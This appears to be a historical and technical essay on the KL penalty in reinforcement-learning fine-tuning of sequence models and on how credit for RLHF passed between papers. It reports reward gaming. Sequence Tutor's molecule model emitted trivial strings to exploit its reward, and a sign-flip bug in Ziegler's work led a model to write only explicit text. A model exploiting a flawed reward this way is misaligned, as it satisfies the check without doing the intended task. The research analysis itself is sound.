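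Reinforcement learning alone did very badly. Its policy almost never took the action that the recorded systems had taken in the same situation. The policy therefore reached situations unlike any in the recordings, where its estimates of future reward were unreliable.

Their solution was to assume a fixed reward U for any action that leads outside the recorded situations. If an action stays within them with probability P and then has an estimated future reward Q, its expected reward is

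P × Q + (1 − P) × U = U + P × (Q − U)

U is the same for every action, so only P × (Q − U) affects the choice. Henderson and colleagues argued that P is roughly proportional to S, the probability that the recorded systems would have taken the action in that state. They trained a second model to predict S by imitation, and their policy takes the action with the highest value of

S × (Q − U)

Suppose the recorded systems would confirm a date with probability 0.6 and offer a flight with probability 0.05, and the estimated rewards are 50 for confirming and 90 for offering. With U = 0, confirming scores 0.6 × 50 = 30 and offering scores 0.05 × 90 = 4.5, so the policy confirms. With U = 48, confirming scores 0.6 × (50 − 48) = 1.2 and offering scores 0.05 × (90 − 48) = 2.1, so the policy offers the flight. A high U lets the policy depart from the recordings more readily, while a very low U makes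 it simply imitate them.

Pure imitation worked best, scoring 114.2 with simulated users. The score fell to 101.3 when the reward estimates changed one decision per dialogue on average, and to 96.0 when they changed five. All these policies beat the best of the four recorded systems, which scored 83.2 when the researchers stopped its dialogues at the first flight offer. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the imitation policy did better than the systems it imitated because it did what most of them would have done, and different systems make different mistakes.

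The simulated users were built from the same recordings as the policy, so its margin over the recorded systems is weak evidence of how it would perform with real callers. The comparison among the policies is more informative. It suggests that, with so few dialogues and so many possible actions, the reward estimates were too poor to justify departing from the actions in the data, even for one decision per call.

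### KL control

Control theorists had a more general way to penalise departures from a reference. In 2007, Emanuel Todorov described a class of problems in which a system behaves in a certain way when nobody controls it, and the controller incurs a penalty for changing that behaviour. A drifting boat, for example, might reach any of several landing places, each with a certain probability. Steering changes those probabilities, and the penalty is the KL divergence between the new and old probabilities.

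Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) showed in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* that, for a class of control problems, finding the best control amounts to minimising a KL divergence. Researchers could therefore solve these problems with existing methods for approximating probabilities, as the paper demonstrated on block stacking and a cooperative game in cases too complex for exact calculation. In 2012, Konrad Rawlik, Marc Toussaint and Sethu Vijayakumar used the policy from the previous round of learning as the reference, so that each round changed the policy only cautiously.

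*Sequence Tutor* uses a trained sequence model as the reference. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model produces sequence x, q(x) the probability under the tuned model, and r(x) the reward. The objective to maximise is

L(q) = (average reward under q) / c − KL(q‖p)

A smaller c gives the reward more weight. The best q follows in four steps.

1. Write the objective as a single sum over all sequences: L(q) = Σ q(x) [r(x)/c − ln(q(x)/p(x))].
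2. Define a new distribution p\*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/c) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(x) exp(r(x)/c) over all sequences and makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Take logarithms and rearrange: r(x)/c = ln(p\*(x)/p(x)) + ln Z.
4. Substitute this into the first step. The terms in p(x) cancel, which leaves L(q) = ln Z − KL(q‖p\*).

Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when q = p\*. The best tuned model therefore multiplies each original probability by exp(reward/c), then rescales the results so they sum to 1.

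For the three replies with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the results are as follows.

| Setting | Reply with reward 0 | Reply with reward 1 | Reply with reward 2 | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| c = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| c = 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

At c = 1, for example, the three products are 0.7 × 1, 0.2 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39, which add up to 1.98. Dividing each by 1.98 gives the probabilities in the table.

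Under this formula, two replies with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the original model, so the tuned model keeps some of the original's variety. A reply with zero probability in the original model stays at zero, however high its reward. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the tuned model, so the arbitrary zero point of a learned reward doesn't matter.

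The penalty rewards the tuned model both for writing sequences that are probable under the original model and for spreading its probability across sequences. Li and colleagues' chatbot reward included the original model's log-probability but not the second part. Without the second part, the example with c = 1 adds only the log of the original probability to each reward, giving −0.36, −0.61 and −0.30. A model that maximised this total would still write the third reply every time.

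The formula also resembles Henderson and colleagues' rule, which multiplies a probability learned from data by a quantity that grows with expected reward. But their policy always took the action with the highest product, and they did not measure a divergence.

### Melodies and molecules

Jaques and her colleagues posted *Sequence Tutor* in November 2016 and published it the following year. They first trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs. It learned to predict the next note well, but the melodies it generated wandered and got stuck repeating notes.

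The rewards came from hand-written rules, many of them based on a composition textbook, and involved no human preferences. The rules rewarded staying in key, repeating short motifs and following a large leap with a suitable step. They deducted 100 points for a note repeated too often but added only 3 for a melody with a single highest or lowest note. A frozen copy of the original network supplied the probabilities for the penalty.

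Jaques and colleagues compared three learning algorithms. The Q-learning version added the original model's log-probability to the reward. Ψ-learning and G-learning used the full KL objective but differed in what the network estimated. The table gives results for 100,000 melodies from each model.

| Measure | Original | Q-learning | Ψ-learning | G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessive repeats | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
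| Notes in a motif | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Leaps resolved | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Melodies with a single highest note | 64.7% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 37.1% |

The heavily penalised fault almost disappeared, while the single highest note, which earned little, became less common.

The researchers also trained a model on the rules alone to test whether the penalty preserved what the original network had learned. The original network gave this model's notes an average probability of about 0.026, the same as for notes picked at random from the 38 options, so by this measure the model retained nothing of the original. All three versions of *Sequence Tutor* stayed closer to the original network, even after three million training steps.

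In 192 paired ratings, online listeners significantly preferred the melodies from all three versions to the original network's. They also preferred Q-learning and Ψ-learning to G-learning, although G-learning had stayed closest to the original. This is good evidence that the rules improved the melodies. It is weaker evidence about the penalty's effect, because the listeners did not hear the model trained on the rules alone. The ratings also don't show an advantage for the full KL objective, since Q-learning did about as well without it.

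The second experiment was on molecules, which chemists can write as strings of characters. Tuning raised the share of strings that described valid molecules from 30% to 36%, and the molecules also became easier to synthesise. But a score for resemblance to known drugs fell from 0.68 to 0.42, even though it was part of the reward. The tuned model tended to generate simple molecules with many carbon atoms, which are usually valid and score well on the other measures.

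Earlier versions of the model exploited the reward in even simpler ways, producing the one-character molecule "N" repeatedly or long chains of carbon. Jaques and colleagues stopped this by penalising strings that were shorter, or had more carbon atoms in a row, than any in the training data.

The KL penalty was therefore not enough to prevent exploitation. It penalizes outputs that the original model would rarely write, but carbon was very common in the original model's output. The penalty also builds up with each character, so very short strings incur less of it. A divergence penalty offers little protection against a flaw in the reward that the model can exploit without moving far from the original.

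### The penalty in preference-based fine-tuning

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used the same KL term with a reward learned from people's choices. They maximized the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which is the *Sequence Tutor* objective multiplied by c, with c renamed β. The optimum is therefore the same, the original probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

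The researchers used the penalty for three purposes. It encourages variety in the output. It also keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, much as Henderson and colleagues kept their policy near the recorded dialogues. In the style tasks, it is also part of the task definition. Raters judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or descriptive, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

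The penalty prevents the model's output from losing its grammar and variety. In a test without it, where a program that recognises positive reviews supplied the reward, two continuations of the same sentence both began with "These These These sound flowed instantly" and went on in the same way.

β was hard to choose because training runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the original model. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target divergence and adjusted β automatically. If the target is 10 and the current divergence is 15, β rises by 2%, the largest change allowed in one step. If the divergence is below the target, β falls.

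The target divergence was 6 for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. At a divergence of 10, the tuned model is about 22,000 times as likely as the original to write its own continuations, averaged on a logarithmic scale. Each continuation has 24 word pieces, so the average factor per piece is only about 1.5. Small changes in word choice can therefore add up to a text that the original would hardly ever have written.

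The formula for the optimum describes where training would end, but actual training may stop well before that. Using a small model and a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the original model and reweighting them. After two million training episodes, the tuned policy was still clearly below the optimum, though more training closed most of the gap.

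One accident showed that the KL penalty keeps text fluent but does not prevent bad behaviour. A programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but with both reversed, training still favoured natural language. Raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

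### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Ziegler and colleagues stated the optimum without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues published a short proof, similar to the four steps above, in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022). They described the penalised objective as a way to match a target distribution, although researchers had developed it to maximise reward.

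Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the target as the result of Bayesian inference, which updates prior beliefs using evidence. The original model is the prior, exp(r/β) measures how strongly the reward supports each text, and β determines how much weight that evidence gets. In the three-reply example with β = 1, the prior probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the evidence supports the replies in the ratio 1 : 2.72 : 7.39. The updated probabilities are the 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37 in the table.

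In practice, this lets developers decide which distribution they want before choosing how to approximate it. If the result is bad, either the target was wrong or the approximation was poor, and these need different fixes.

Sampling is an alternative to reinforcement learning. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to behave normally but never swear, and the original model swears in 10% of its replies. The company can discard those replies and draw again. Every other reply then becomes 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as probable as before, which gives exactly the desired distribution without any training. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the equivalence proof in work on simulating reinforcement learning for black-box agents, and notes that the same result underlies a standard method of approximate inference. However, sampling becomes inefficient when the target is far from the original. For a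 divergence of 10, a developer might need tens of thousands of samples to find one suitable text.

Korbak and colleagues ask whether reinforcement learning is an adequate framework for tuning language models. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence term leads to degeneration, whereas other methods that minimise a divergence work well without reinforcement learning. This is a strong argument that the divergence term matters, but a weaker one against the framework, because reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty and divergence minimisation have the same objective and optimum, and the reward still determines the direction in which the model moves.

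The choice of divergence also matters in practice. Suppose the target distribution gives two answers equal probability, and a tuned model always gives the first. The divergence that reinforcement learning minimises is then ln 2, or about 0.69, a moderate penalty. The reverse divergence, which ordinary prediction training and some alternative methods minimise, is infinite, because the model gives no probability to the second answer, which should appear half the time. A model tuned with the usual KL penalty can therefore lose variety even though the exact optimum would preserve it.

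Korbak and colleagues also list limitations of their Bayesian account. It doesn't predict Anthropic researchers' finding that the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. It also gives little guidance on choosing β. And because it takes the reward as given, it doesn't prevent a flawed reward from producing a flawed model.

An explicit KL penalty may not be the best way to limit drift. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen limit. It can raise the predicted reward at a given divergence without raising the true reward, in which case it doesn't help prevent over-optimisation. Proximal policy optimisation, the usual training algorithm, also limits how much the policy changes in each step, so drift is still restrained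 without a KL penalty.

### Training for reasoning

When developers train a model to solve mathematical problems, a program can usually check the final answer. In 2025, several groups dropped the KL penalty from this kind of training. Zichen Liu and colleagues argued that the penalty is needed mainly because a learned reward is reliable only near the original model's output. A program that checks answers stays reliable however far the model moves, so they set β to zero. This also saved the memory and computing needed to run the original model alongside the tuned one.

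Qiying Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University left the penalty out of their method, DAPO, because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Their model beat a comparable one from DeepSeek on a mathematics competition after half as many training steps. They had also changed several other things, so the result shows that training can succeed without the penalty, but not how much removing it helped. To keep the model's answers varied without the penalty, they had to change the training algorithm to let improbable words gain probability faster. Without this change, the model's answers to a question became nearly identical.

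Other groups kept the penalty. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps and found that the penalty helped keep training stable. They periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the tuned one, so the penalty limited how fast the model drifted more than how far. Rawlik and his colleagues' method had similarly used the policy from the previous round as its reference. The Nvidia group suggested that teams that dropped the penalty had mostly started from models with no supervised training in reasoning, whereas their own starting model already reasoned fairly well and so had more ability to lose by drifting.

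DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model describes varying the penalty by subject and finding that a weak penalty, or none, worked better in areas such as mathematics. In 2026, DéjàQ still combined the penalty with an automatic check. Whether to use the penalty therefore seems to depend on more than having an exact reward. An exact check removes the need to keep the tuned model within the range where a reward model is valid, but it doesn't preserve variety in the output or skills that the check never tests.

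Reinforcement learning may also preserve such skills better than the early work suggested. In 2025, Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal at MIT compared it with supervised training on new tasks. At the same level of success on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less of their earlier abilities, even without a KL penalty. The amount of forgetting closely tracked the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning reinforces texts the model already writes, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model among the many that would work. *Sequence Tutor*'s rules-only model had drifted until the original network gave its notes about the same probability as random ones, but it was trained with a different learning algorithm and with rules that many unusual melodies could satisfy.

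## How scholarly credit was given

When Ziegler and colleagues added the KL penalty in 2019, they wrote that they were following Natasha Jaques and her co-authors. Three years later, OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, used the same penalty without a citation. Researchers often stop crediting the source of a technique once it becomes standard. This case is fairly easy to trace because a few overlapping teams wrote the main papers within five years.

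### What the 2017 paper acknowledges

In a single sentence, Christiano and colleagues cite ten earlier works on learning from people's ratings or rankings. Two come from dialogue research. In the 2012 paper, Sugiyama and colleagues learned a reward from rankings of conversations, and the 2016 paper by El Asri and colleagues is on score-based inverse reinforcement learning. A third work on the list is the language game with coloured blocks. In the next paragraphs, Christiano and colleagues explain in some detail how their method differs from those of Akrour, Wilson and Knox, but they don't return to the dialogue papers, so the two dialogue citations are only weak evidence of influence.

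The 2017 paper's acknowledgements suggest a slight link to El Asri's paper. The first two of the nine people thanked for reading drafts are Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot, who both co-wrote El Asri's paper. By then they worked at DeepMind, as did three of the 2017 paper's six authors. The team may therefore have known about score-based learning while it designed the experiments. It is just as possible that Pietquin or Piot mentioned their own paper after reading a draft, in which case it had no influence on the method. Akrour's and Wilson's papers account for most of the design without that influence. The 2017 paper shows no personal link to Sugiyama's group at NTT.

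Christiano and colleagues made a fairly narrow claim to novelty. They said their work provided "the first evidence" that learning from preferences could be scaled up economically to the best reinforcement learning systems of the time. Their method required people to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

### What later papers kept

The next papers applied the method to language, so the dialogue research was more relevant to them than it had been to the work on robots. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues improved on the 2019 summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using larger models and more carefully supervised raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues trained a general assistant, described in *Training a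 Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

These teams cited some dialogue research, nearly all of it recent. They cited Sanghyun Yi and colleagues, who had fine-tuned a spoken dialogue system using scores learned from people, and Braden Hancock and colleagues, who had built a chatbot that asked dissatisfied users what it should have said. They also cited Google's dialogue model LaMDA, which was trained partly on people's ratings. The table lists the works that each paper cites as earlier research on learning from feedback or as a source for the KL penalty. For the last two rows, it covers only each paper's related work section.

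| Paper | Dialogue | Emotion as a signal | KL control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues (2017) | Sugiyama (2012), El Asri (2016) | None | None |
| Ziegler and colleagues (2019) | Li (2016), Jaques (2019), Yi (2019), Hancock (2019) | Jaques (2019) | Jaques (2017 and 2019) |
| Stiennon and colleagues (2020) | Jaques (2019), Yi (2019), Hancock (2019) | Jaques (2019) | Jaques (2019) |
| Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | Jaques (2019), Yi (2019), Hancock (2019) | Jaques (2019) | None |
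| Bai and colleagues (2022) | LaMDA (2022) | None | None |
| Lambert and colleagues (2023) | None | None | None |

The papers after 2017 do not cite Sugiyama or El Asri. None of the first four papers cites Levin's work on conversation as a decision problem, Walker's email system or NJFun. Rosalind Picard appears only as a co-author of Jaques's 2019 chatbot paper. A name in a reference list can also mislead, since the 2017 paper cites Emanuel Todorov, an originator of KL control, for a physics simulator.

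Successive papers gave less credit for the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues named both *Sequence Tutor* and the 2019 chatbot paper as models for their work. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues credited the penalty only to the chatbot paper, a study of users' sentiment, and listed *Sequence Tutor* among studies that optimise automatic scores. The idea had come from control theory, and Jaques had first tried it on melodies. Ouyang and colleagues described the penalty without citing a source, although they said that their reinforcement learning followed Stiennon's paper. A reader of the InstructGPT paper could still trace the penalty to *Sequence Tutor* through the older papers but would have no particular reason to try.

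Accounts of the general history also became shorter. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) described "a long line of work" on learning from human judgements, with ten citations. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues mentioned "a long history" of such work but cited only papers from 2017 and 2018, as recent applications to deep learning. By 2022, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that RLHF was "originally developed" for simulated robots and Atari games, citing the 2017 paper and a 2018 successor. This is correct if "RLHF" means the deep learning version, but the earlier work cited in the 2017 paper contradicts it if the term means learning a reward from people and training on it.

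Part of the reason is that researchers reuse their own lists. Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 paper names nine studies that used human feedback as a reward in other areas, from dialogue to evidence extraction. Ouyang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2020 paper, name the same nine in the same order. Two of the nine don't belong there. Bahdanau's 2016 translation experiments used an automatic score, and the 2020 paper also lists them, correctly, under automatic scores. Woon Sang Cho and colleagues' study of review writing used a reward learned from existing text, according to Ziegler and colleagues. Reusing a list isn't improper, but it preserves omissions as well as errors. After Sugiyama and El Asri dropped out in 2019, someone would have had to search for their work to restore it.

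### Testing today's claims

On her website, Jaques writes that OpenAI's RLHF research built on techniques from her doctorate, both for tuning language models and for using people's feedback. This influence is documented for the KL penalty, since OpenAI's researchers said in print that they followed her, and they used the same term in the objective. Their explicit credit is more informative because they could have got the idea from other work, such as the 2017 analysis of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty by John Schulman, Xi Chen and Pieter Abbeel.

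The evidence on human feedback is weaker. Ouyang and colleagues write that work in areas such as dialogue, including her 2019 paper, influenced the research on summaries, but they make this claim about all nine studies together and don't explain what the influence was. The reward model, the other main part of the method, came from the 2017 paper, two years before her chatbots.

Jaques made the same distinction in early 2023, when the podcast TalkRL asked her how her work related to ChatGPT. She traced the penalty to her 2016 work on music and molecules, and said that OpenAI's approach differed from her 2019 paper because it trained a reward model, an idea she credited to OpenAI's earlier research. She saw a good argument for a reward model, since developers can query it as often as they like. A network that predicted viewers' expressions had served a similar purpose in her 2018 drawing study,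 but she and her colleagues cited the 2017 paper there.

Others have credited both Jaques and Christiano in broader terms. In a 2025 fellowship profile, *Natasha Jaques*, Schmidt Sciences credits her with "foundational techniques" for training language models with RLHF. The US Department of Commerce appointed Christiano to its AI Safety Institute in April 2024 and wrote that he had pioneered work on RLHF. The two descriptions are compatible if they refer to different parts of the method. If they mean that each researcher originated the whole method, both go beyond what the papers show, and neither researcher claimed this in the work discussed here.

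Affective computing is linked to the KL penalty only through the career of Jaques, who was in Picard's group. Picard is not an author of *Sequence Tutor*, and the paper uses no emotional data. Jaques's use of smiles and friendly messages as rewards did come from affective computing, but OpenAI's papers cite it without adopting it.

### Researchers who changed fields

Citations don't capture much of the knowledge that researchers take from job to job. Pietquin is probably the clearest example. He built a user simulator for his 2004 thesis, worked on inferring rewards from dialogues with El Asri, Piot and Geist, and then moved to DeepMind and later to Google's research laboratory in Paris. Geist also joined Google. In 2019 and 2020 the two published theoretical work on regularised reinforcement learning, including an analysis of why a KL penalty helps. They found that penalising divergence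 from the previous policy in effect averages successive value estimates, so errors partly cancel instead of building up.

Both then worked on language models. In 2023 they helped write a Google study that trained summarisers on a reward from a program that checks whether the source text supports a summary. That year Geist and Piot also contributed to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which replaces the reward model with a model of which of two answers people prefer. A single score per answer can't represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The method looks for a policy whose answers would not lose on average to those of any other policy. In 2024 Pietquin, by then at the language model company Cohere, co-wrote *Back to Basics* with Arash Ahmadian and others. They argued that developers can treat a whole answer as one action and use a much simpler algorithm than the usual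 one.

Ryan Lowe studied dialogue systems at McGill University under Joelle Pineau, who in 2000 had helped apply POMDPs to a robot's conversations. In 2017 he, Pineau and others published *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, which trained a neural network to predict how people would score a chatbot's replies. The network was very close to a reward model, but they used it for evaluation rather than training. Lowe then joined OpenAI, where he co-wrote the 2020 paper on summaries and co-led the InstructGPT team. Neither the summary paper nor the InstructGPT paper cites his 2017 work.

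Jaques also had direct contact with OpenAI as a mentor in its Scholars programme, according to her MIT Media Lab profile page. In 2020 she mentored Kamal Ndousse, who joined Anthropic the following year and is the third author of the paper by Bai and colleagues. But she and Ndousse worked on agents that learn from watching other agents, and OpenAI had already adopted the penalty by then. Their contact therefore can't explain how the penalty reached OpenAI, though it does show how small the field was.

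### Old work at scale, or something new?

The case that preference-based fine-tuning is old work done at a larger scale rests mainly on what its developers wrote. Christiano and colleagues said that others had considered the basic approach, and Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as a direct application of it to a broad range of language tasks. Some of the engineering also had precedents. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers to the same request, and the researchers turned each ranking into pairs, up to 36 for nine answers. SPoT's developers had done much the same in 2001 with up to 20 wordings of a turn. When tuning made InstructGPT worse at some standard tests, the researchers mixed ordinary word prediction back into the training. Bahdanau's team and Google had used a similar mixture in 2016, but with human-written answers instead of general text.

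Those who consider RLHF a new method can point to experiments in which model size changed the result. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters worse at a range of standard language tests. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tasks presented without examples and did as well as before on tasks with examples. They noted that studying only small models could have led to the wrong conclusion. The evidence on size is mixed, however, because InstructGPT did worse on some tests even with 175 billion parameters until its developers changed the training, and Ziegler's style experiments had worked with 774 million.

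The effects of feedback are stronger evidence of a real difference between the earlier and later systems. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT could summarise code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although such requests were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on judgements of Reddit summaries, and its summaries of news articles were nearly as good as the human-written references. NJFun, by contrast, needed separate data for every combination of state and action. It had to learn what to do from feedback, whereas a fairly small amount of feedback mostly draws out abilities that a pretrained language model already has.

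In 2012 Sugiyama, Meguro and colleagues published a way to learn rewards from the order of people's ratings. In 2021 they built large Japanese chatbots at NTT, with up to 1.6 billion parameters, but trained them by ordinary imitation of example conversations. This is a further sign that adding scale to the older work was not an obvious step.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about where the ideas came from and the other is about what the finished system can do. For example, a system that nobody could have built before 2019 can have a formula from 1952 at its core.

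A third view is that several groups discovered the parts separately, and for some parts the evidence is excellent. In 2011 Akrour's group and a German group including Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz and Eyke Hüllermeier presented preference-based reinforcement learning at the same conference. In September 2019 Böhm's team, mostly at Darmstadt, and Ziegler's team posted their papers on summaries within weeks of each other. Böhm's team learned a reward from ratings of about 2,500 summaries, and people preferred the summaries it produced to those from a model trained on an automatic score.

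The KL penalty was not a separate discovery, since OpenAI's researchers said whom they followed. The sources for reward models are mixed. Stiennon and colleagues trace their approach to "learning to rank", research on ordering search results that goes back to the 1980s and includes work using people's clicks. SPoT's ranking algorithm came from the same broad area, so its similarity to later reward models may simply reflect a shared source.

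### Why the dialogue research dropped out

Christiano's team cited both Sugiyama's and El Asri's papers in 2017, even though Sugiyama's four-page paper appeared at Interspeech, a speech conference, and El Asri's at a conference on autonomous agents. Two years later, a paper that three of the same people co-wrote cited neither. The common explanation for forgotten work, that the fields had separate conferences, doesn't explain this omission well. It better explains why Levin and Walker never appeared in the citations.

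Vocabulary probably matters more for newcomers. Dialogue researchers wrote about dialogue managers, user satisfaction and interaction quality, while later researchers wrote about policies, preferences and alignment. Someone searching for "reinforcement learning from human feedback" is unlikely to find a paper on "dialog control". This may partly explain why the 2026 studies of simulated customers made so little use of the warnings from 2005, but it can't explain an omission by people who had already read the paper.

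The move to company laboratories could have both helped and hindered the citing of earlier dialogue research. It brought people with knowledge of dialogue, such as Pietquin and Lowe, into the teams or close to them, but the teams also built quickly on their own previous papers and naturally cited those first. The simplest explanation for which work was cited may be its usefulness. A related-work section helps readers place a new result, and a method for an appointment scheduler with about 80 states offered little practical help to somebody tuning GPT-2.

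The American sociologist Robert Merton used the term "obliteration by incorporation" for what happens when a result becomes so familiar that people use it without naming its source. The KL penalty is a good example, though it took only three years, which is unusually fast. Merton also noticed that people tend to credit an idea to whoever introduced them to it, even when that person had named an earlier source. The InstructGPT paper's account of where RLHF was "originally developed" closely fits this pattern, because the 2017 paper had listed its predecessors.

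Merton's best-known pattern is the Matthew effect, from a 1968 paper. When a famous scientist and an obscure one make comparable contributions, the famous one gets most of the credit. Merton relied heavily on interviews by Harriet Zuckerman and later wrote that she should have been a co-author. The summarisation papers of September 2019 come close to a test of the effect, since they made similar contributions and their teams were unequally famous. Researchers now cite Ziegler's paper, from OpenAI, far more often than Böhm's. However, the OpenAI team also used larger models, covered more tasks, released its code and wrote the next papers in the series. Stiennon and colleagues did credit Böhm's paper, naming it alongside Ziegler's as work they followed. Fame may have contributed to the difference in citations, but this comparison can't separate it from the OpenAI team's other advantages.

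### Assumptions that outlived their sources

Lambert and colleagues are concerned more with what RLHF inherited from earlier researchers than with fairness to them. They trace the measurement of preferences from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Jeremy Bentham and Frank Ramsey to modern reinforcement learning, and warn that assumptions left over from earlier technologies can become blind spots. They distinguish assumptions, which are explicit in a theory, from presumptions, which are habits of practice that nobody argues for.

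Control engineers usually optimise something with a clear best value, such as the energy a machine uses. RLHF developers use the same kind of algorithm to maximise a model of human preferences, which has no such optimum. They also presume that one function can represent many people's preferences at once, and they routinely pool the choices of all their raters, although economists have argued for decades about whether combining preferences in this way makes sense. Finally, they presume that a rater's preferences stay the same over a long series of judgements.

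Lambert and colleagues also ask why writing on RLHF so rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning. They attribute this mainly to the engineering path that happened to produce a stable method. The same explanation could apply to the dialogue research, since people who want to use a working method read the papers that describe it.

Their own history has a similar gap. They trace a move from control problems to language models and describe that shift as the main source of risk. They quote a 2009 paper by Satinder Singh and others on what rewards mean, but don't mention that Singh had helped to train NJFun on telephone conversations years earlier. Dialogue researchers had already run into several of the problems on the list, which prompted Cobot's separate policies, Paek's doubts about a fixed reward and the NTT group's objection to adding up ratings. These systems were small, and their results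 wouldn't settle how to combine the preferences of a billion users, but they do show that the difficulties arose with language long before language models.

The loss can also affect practical decisions. On TalkRL, Jaques suggested that developers could learn from signals people give anyway, such as how often they rephrase a request before they stop. The same year, Lambert and colleagues warned against treating repeated questions and similar behaviour as a stand-in for preferences without checking how training would change what that behaviour means. Jaques's group had already had problems with implicit signals in 2020, when the chatbot that drew the most positive responses got lower ratings than the untrained one. The InstructGPT paper cites the group's optimistic 2019 study but not the 2020 one.
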